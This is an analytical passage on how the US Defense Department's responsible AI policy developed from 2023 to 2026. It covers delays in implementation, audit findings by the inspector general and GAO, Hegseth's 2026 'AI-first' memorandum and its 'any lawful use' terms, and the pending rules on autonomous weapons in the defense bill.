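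The CDAO built the toolkit the way the 2023 strategy recommends. The *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* calls it a "minimum viable product" and promises additions such as standard contract language. Most of the first tools were open-source products from industry, which the office expected to replace with its own. It warned staff that listing a tool did not mean endorsing it. Early release suits a checklist fairly well because users can complain about a badly worded question and the office can change it, and the other reviews still apply in the meantime.

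By autumn 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*, Matthew Johnson, the department's head of responsible AI, was describing one version of the toolkit made with NATO and further versions under way for civilian agencies. He hoped that countries with matching procedures could accept each other's tests, which would save time when they connect their systems. In December 2024 the CDAO released an edition for generative AI. This work suggests an active office, but it is weaker evidence of change in the department's own programs, because a toolkit can reach many audiences without changing how a busy program office tests its software.

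### The implementation guidance and the inspector general

Implementation of the strategy itself was slower. At the launch, the CDAO expected to publish implementation guidance within two months, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon's CDAO Developing Guidance To Implement New AI Strategy*, but it shared the guidance about four months later, in March 2024. The 1 January deadline for components to choose a lead office therefore passed before they had seen the instructions that office was supposed to follow.

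In 2022, GAO recommended that the department set up regular reviews of its AI strategy. It closed that recommendation because the guidance describes an annual process for deciding whether the strategy needs updating. It closed another, on outcomes and accountability, partly because the guidance explains how to develop performance indicators and keep checking that they are relevant. In both cases, GAO credited the department for having a process and did not require it to show that a review had improved anything or that any indicator measured responsible use.

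The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024), published on 14 November, described the implementation plan as still a draft in June 2024, three months after GAO says the CDAO shared it. The CDAO's acting policy chief, John Turner, disputed this, replying that the office had emailed the guidance to data leaders on 12 March 2024 (he wrote 2023, evidently by mistake). He argued that the guidance needed no signature of its own because the department had already signed the strategy.

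However, one of the CDAO's own analysts had told the inspectors that the office had not issued the plan because the strategy took longer than expected. The disagreement ended when the CDAO provided a final version and the inspectors closed the recommendation. It was partly about words, but a component can also set aside an unsigned document sent by email more easily than a formal order.

The guidance brought representatives of 44 organizations to working group meetings in March and May 2024 to plan how to measure progress. The group was due to report to the council of senior officials at the end of the fiscal year and annually after that.

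Formal policy was further behind. Hicks had wanted a charter for the CDAO by 1 June 2022, and it was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed the amount of coordination it required and a shortage of staff to publish policies. The inspectors found more than 60 official documents that still named the CDAO's predecessors as their owners, and the new drafts would replace or cancel only six of them. Turner conceded that the inspectors had made "a credible claim" that the department might not be getting the full benefits of AI, but he denied that a missing implementation plan was to blame.

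These findings bear on responsible AI only indirectly. The inspectors had also intended to examine how the CDAO bought and developed AI, but they narrowed the evaluation to strategy and policy. They did not test whether any system complied with the ethical principles, and the consequence of delay that they emphasized was lost benefits rather than harm to anyone. Still, the Pathway relied on named offices doing their assigned work, which is difficult when the office in charge has no settled description of its own authority.

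The CDAO did not receive its charter until November 2024, according to GAO. The companion document, which was meant to define the components' duties when working together on AI, was still unpublished when the Biden administration left office in January 2025.

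## Responsible AI after the change of administration, 2025 and 2026

### The CDAO's move in August 2025

On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The office's chief had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. Feinberg also gave Michael 60 days to deliver a new AI strategy and three months to recommend changes to the office's nine-month-old charter, Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

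Feinberg's stated reasons were to put one official in charge of AI strategy, development and implementation, and to link research more closely with use in the field, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). In its announcement, CDAO (2025), the office added that the department wanted to become an "AI-first enterprise" that quickly adopts commercial technology.

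The Congressional Research Service nonetheless called the move "an effective demotion". It quoted Jack Shanahan, the first director of the JAIC, who thought troops would conclude AI "isn't a priority". Supporters replied that the office would now be alongside the engineers and could get AI from the laboratory to the battlefield faster.

Shanahan was talking about AI in general, and his prediction looks wrong given what followed. His point about rank applies better to responsible AI. The CDAO's staff had to persuade the services to spend their own money on the Pathway, which is easier with the deputy secretary's support. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, is a partial precedent. Senior officials reportedly said that answering to the same under secretary had "impeded its influence", and Congress later ordered the unit's director to report to the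 secretary.

### Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026

The new strategy was about three months late. Secretary Pete Hegseth signed it on 9 January 2026 and presented it three days later in a speech at SpaceX's launch site in Texas. In the six-page memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and set up seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to leading commercial models. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Each project has a single accountable leader, who reports progress monthly and had six months to arrange a first demonstration by users.

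Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. To make this possible, he created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

One passage deals with responsible AI, under a heading that promises to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". It contains three main orders:

- The department must not use models whose ideological "tuning" makes their answers less truthful. The CDAO had 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity, which would be a primary criterion for buying models.
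- The department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". These constraints are the limits that AI companies put on what customers may do with their products. Acquisition officials had 180 days to add "any lawful use" terms to contracts for AI services.
- The CDAO must bring all the department's existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum.

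In the speech, Hegseth redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department employs securely and within the law, as reported by Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. "Gone are the days of equitable AI," Hegseth said, associating the idea with diversity programs and social justice. He wanted models that were accurate, relevant to the mission and free of ideological limits on lawful use. "We will judge AI models on this standard alone," he said, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Accelerate like hell’* (2026).

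The new definition is much narrower than the five principles of 2020. It leaves out human accountability, auditable methods and the ability to switch a system off. The military already had to obey the law, and security was already part of the "reliable" principle. Truthfulness is a sensible requirement for a chatbot but less useful for judging software that steers a drone. The "equitable" principle that Hegseth rejected was a promise to minimize unintended bias, and such bias can have nothing to do with politics. A vehicle detector trained mostly on desert images, for instance, may miss tanks in a forest.

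Hegseth had serious reasons for wanting to move faster. Commercial models improve within months, while the department, he said in the speech, runs on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). He also wrote that new models are becoming more robust as well as smarter. If so, a long approval process can leave troops with a tool that is weaker and less safe than what the public can buy.

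The case for "any lawful use" rests partly on who should decide how the military uses AI. An Air Force strategy published in April (Department of the Air Force, 2026) justifies the policy on the grounds that US law, rather than "arbitrary private-sector policy", should govern the service's use of AI. Voters can remove a government whose military policy they dislike, but they have no such power over a software company. Commanders also have good reason to avoid a tool that its vendor could restrict during an operation.

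The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) calls the standard "a legal floor" that does not establish whether safety standards or protections for civil liberties are adequate. Anthropic tested the policy in February 2026 by insisting that the department not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The two sides were still in court that October.

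Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to do what people intend, but Hegseth did not define the word and may have meant it more loosely. His claim is plausible for an assistant that drafts routine emails, since a bad draft wastes only a few minutes, but much harder to accept for an agent involved in choosing targets. In the memorandum, he applies the claim to both uses without giving evidence.

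### What continued from 2023 and what changed

Much of the memorandum resembled the 2023 strategy, in which the Department of Defense promised a "continuous, outcome-driven, and user-focused" cycle of development, deployment and feedback. Hegseth likewise wanted to give operators tools and hear back "within days not years". He too treated early failure as a way to learn, preferred small teams to central planning and relied on commercial products. He even enforced a Biden-era memorandum from May 2021 that requires components to catalog their data.

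The argument for speed changed, however. In 2023 the department claimed that frequent releases would make systems more ethical and trustworthy. Hegseth also expected quick cycles to improve the technology, but he presented the remaining flaws as acceptable in exchange for speed. His position is in one way more candid, because program managers can tell from it which to choose when speed and caution conflict.

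The main change on barriers is that the new board can decide which requirements are unnecessary and waive them immediately. The 2023 strategy never settled which barriers were unnecessary. Hegseth's list of areas where he wanted to eliminate "blockers" includes testing and certification, which the 2023 strategy had called essential to responsible AI. His wording could refer to the tests themselves or to whatever delays them.

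The Department of the Air Force took this to mean lighter testing. Under its strategy, testers should provide "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision, not an exhaustive checklist". They must still assess safety continuously and demand more evidence for riskier missions, which is a reasonable way to ration their time. But the department also told its data and AI board to shift from managing risk to "aggressive barrier removal", which leaves it unclear who on the board would argue for more testing.

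Measurement also changed. Like the 2023 strategy, the memorandum has no indicator for responsible AI, but it does call for measuring how fast teams deploy systems, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Future funding is to depend mainly on usage and mission effects. Measuring mission effects could expose a tool that fails badly, but measuring deployment speed and usage could reward misplaced trust.

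The 2026 memorandum breaks most sharply with the 2023 strategy on ethics. It mentions neither ethics nor privacy, both of which the strategy covered. Defense One (2026) reported that the memorandum "casts suspicion on the concept of AI responsibility", which seems fair given the heading, although Hegseth kept the term for his own purposes.

Some of the earlier responsible AI content survives under other names. The Air Force's three guiding principles for AI cover lawful use, agility and readiness, and include none of the Defense Department's five ethical principles. But the document containing the Air Force principles also calls for "robust fallback mechanisms" and for staff to understand the operational risks of unintended bias. An engineer whose manager allowed time for it could do much responsible AI work under those provisions.

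### Whether the older documents remain in force

Hegseth's memorandum does not name or revoke the 2023 strategy or the 2020 principles, whereas the 2023 strategy expressly replaced its predecessors. Officials have continued to treat the 2023 strategy as valid. In April 2026, the Department of the Air Force cited it, alongside Hegseth's memorandum, as an authority for its own strategy. In October, GAO still described responsible AI as the Defense Department's way of implementing the ethical principles and treated the Pathway as the source of each office's duties.

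The department's launch article for the 2023 strategy now carries a notice that it belongs to a "historical collection" and may be outdated. The notice does not repeal the strategy.

The principles and the strategy most likely remain in force, but with less authority than before. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to align existing guidance with his memorandum, so the memorandum prevails where the two conflict, most directly over the "equitable" principle. The principles and the Pathway are also departmental policy rather than statute, so a board that can waive non-statutory requirements could waive them.

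The principles had their strongest basis in Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, which is now also under revision. President Trump's national security memorandum NSPM-11, issued on 5 June 2026, gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. Trump also rescinded Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

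Some legislators seem to have expected the principles to change. A bill on autonomous weapons in the U.S. Congress defines the principles as those the department adopted in February 2020, "as in effect on January 1, 2025". If the bill became law, later edits by the department would not change that definition.

### GAO's audit of October 2026

The best evidence of what became of the Pathway is an audit GAO published on 14 October 2026, which senators had requested in 2024. The auditors asked ten components about one AI project each. The ten were the five military services, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

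The department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. GAO's ten cases can show that a problem exists, but GAO warned that they cannot show how common it is.

The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). It closed on the day Feinberg moved the CDAO and about five months before Hegseth signed his memorandum. GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026, but the survey answers mostly describe the Biden administration's system, which the new administration had not yet redesigned.

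GAO found that 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete in April 2026, nearly four years after Hicks signed it (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The count is a rough measure of progress, because appointing a responsible AI lead counts as much as a far harder task would.

A 2023 memorandum authorized ten positions for the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled as of February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured. The division was supposed to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, as the Pathway had argued. With seven positions empty, the department has hardly tested whether this works.

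The Responsible AI Working Council, which Hicks had created in 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said that other work had taken priority, including the December 2024 toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide project on managing AI risks. The gap began before the change of administration, so Hegseth's priorities cannot explain all of it.

Officials from four components told GAO that, during the gap in the council's meetings, they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with. Bot Mutiny reported that Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their work on the Pathway, and that the Air Force struggled to learn from other components while it set up its own oversight. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter defining its duties or how often it meets, and GAO considered it "at risk of lapsing again".

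The survey answers on individual projects were mixed:

| Question | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Has the component taken steps in its guidance toward an oversight body? | Nine had |
| Has it taken steps in its guidance toward oversight activities? | Seven had |
| Do any of the project's requirements match the responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs once it is in use? | Seven said yes; three did not know |
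| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | Six had; four had not |

The answer on requirements is the most serious because requirements determine what contractors must deliver. Czyz pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still add what is missing, which would be cheaper before the department signs contracts.

Nine components had taken steps toward oversight bodies, which is a better result, but a step in guidance can fall well short of a board that meets and rejects projects. Finding risks is part of responsible development, so the four teams that had found none may deserve more attention than the six that had identified some, which NPR presented as a cause for concern.

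Two written responses described more practical obstacles. The Marine Corps said it could not get responsible AI tools on its classified systems, and the Air Force said companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. More staff at the CDAO might solve the first problem, but solving the second depends on what the department requires of companies when it buys their models.

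Czyz also explained that compliance was so uneven because the tenets come from "a memo" and "not a department instruction". People who build AI for the military understood the tenets to be important, but nobody had made them rules.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both by email. It had carried out neither by 22 October, but only eight days had passed. The officials' forecast about vacancies is a stronger reason to doubt that it will follow through. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on older recommendations about collaboration and the AI workforce. According to GAO's record of open recommendations, the department had responded to one of these by promising to label its AI jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money.

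### Procurement, the new name and the defense bill

Six days after the audit, the department's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, issued guidance on buying large language models. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the guidance implements a 2025 order from President Trump requiring such models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Compliance is mandatory. The guidance includes templates for choosing what a vendor must disclose, standard wording for solicitations and contract language for enforcing the terms. Components can adapt these to the risk of each purchase.

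Some of this could serve the older principles. Under Trump's order, a model's answers must indicate uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete, which would help anyone who relies on them. Vendors must also supply enough documentation for the department to judge compliance, which might help address the Air Force's complaint about opaque models. But the rules concern language models, so they have little effect on target recognition software.

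The department made compliance with its neutrality requirements compulsory and gave contracting officers text they can paste into an agreement. The voluntary Responsible AI Toolkit, by contrast, was released before its contract language was ready.

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language, and the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Cameron Stanley, its chief since January, said that existing programs would continue "uninterrupted". Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the order does not change existing AI regulations.

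The redesign of the office's website matters more for accountability. By late November the site listed only Stanley and his principal deputy, and Vincent reported that spokespersons would not confirm who ran Maven, the department's main AI platform for command and targeting. The site no longer shows who is in charge of responsible AI, although the Pathway relied on naming the office responsible for each task.

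Congress may put some of these commitments into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027 with rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop these systems, and that the systems record how they selected targets. The department would log failures and near misses in a central repository, and it could not use AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

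Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while only the committee had approved the Senate text. The committee's rules would have a major advantage over the principles and the Pathway, because the Barrier Removal Board could not waive rules set in statute. They would still need people to enforce them. The committee assigned the department's operational testing office to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the department had proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.
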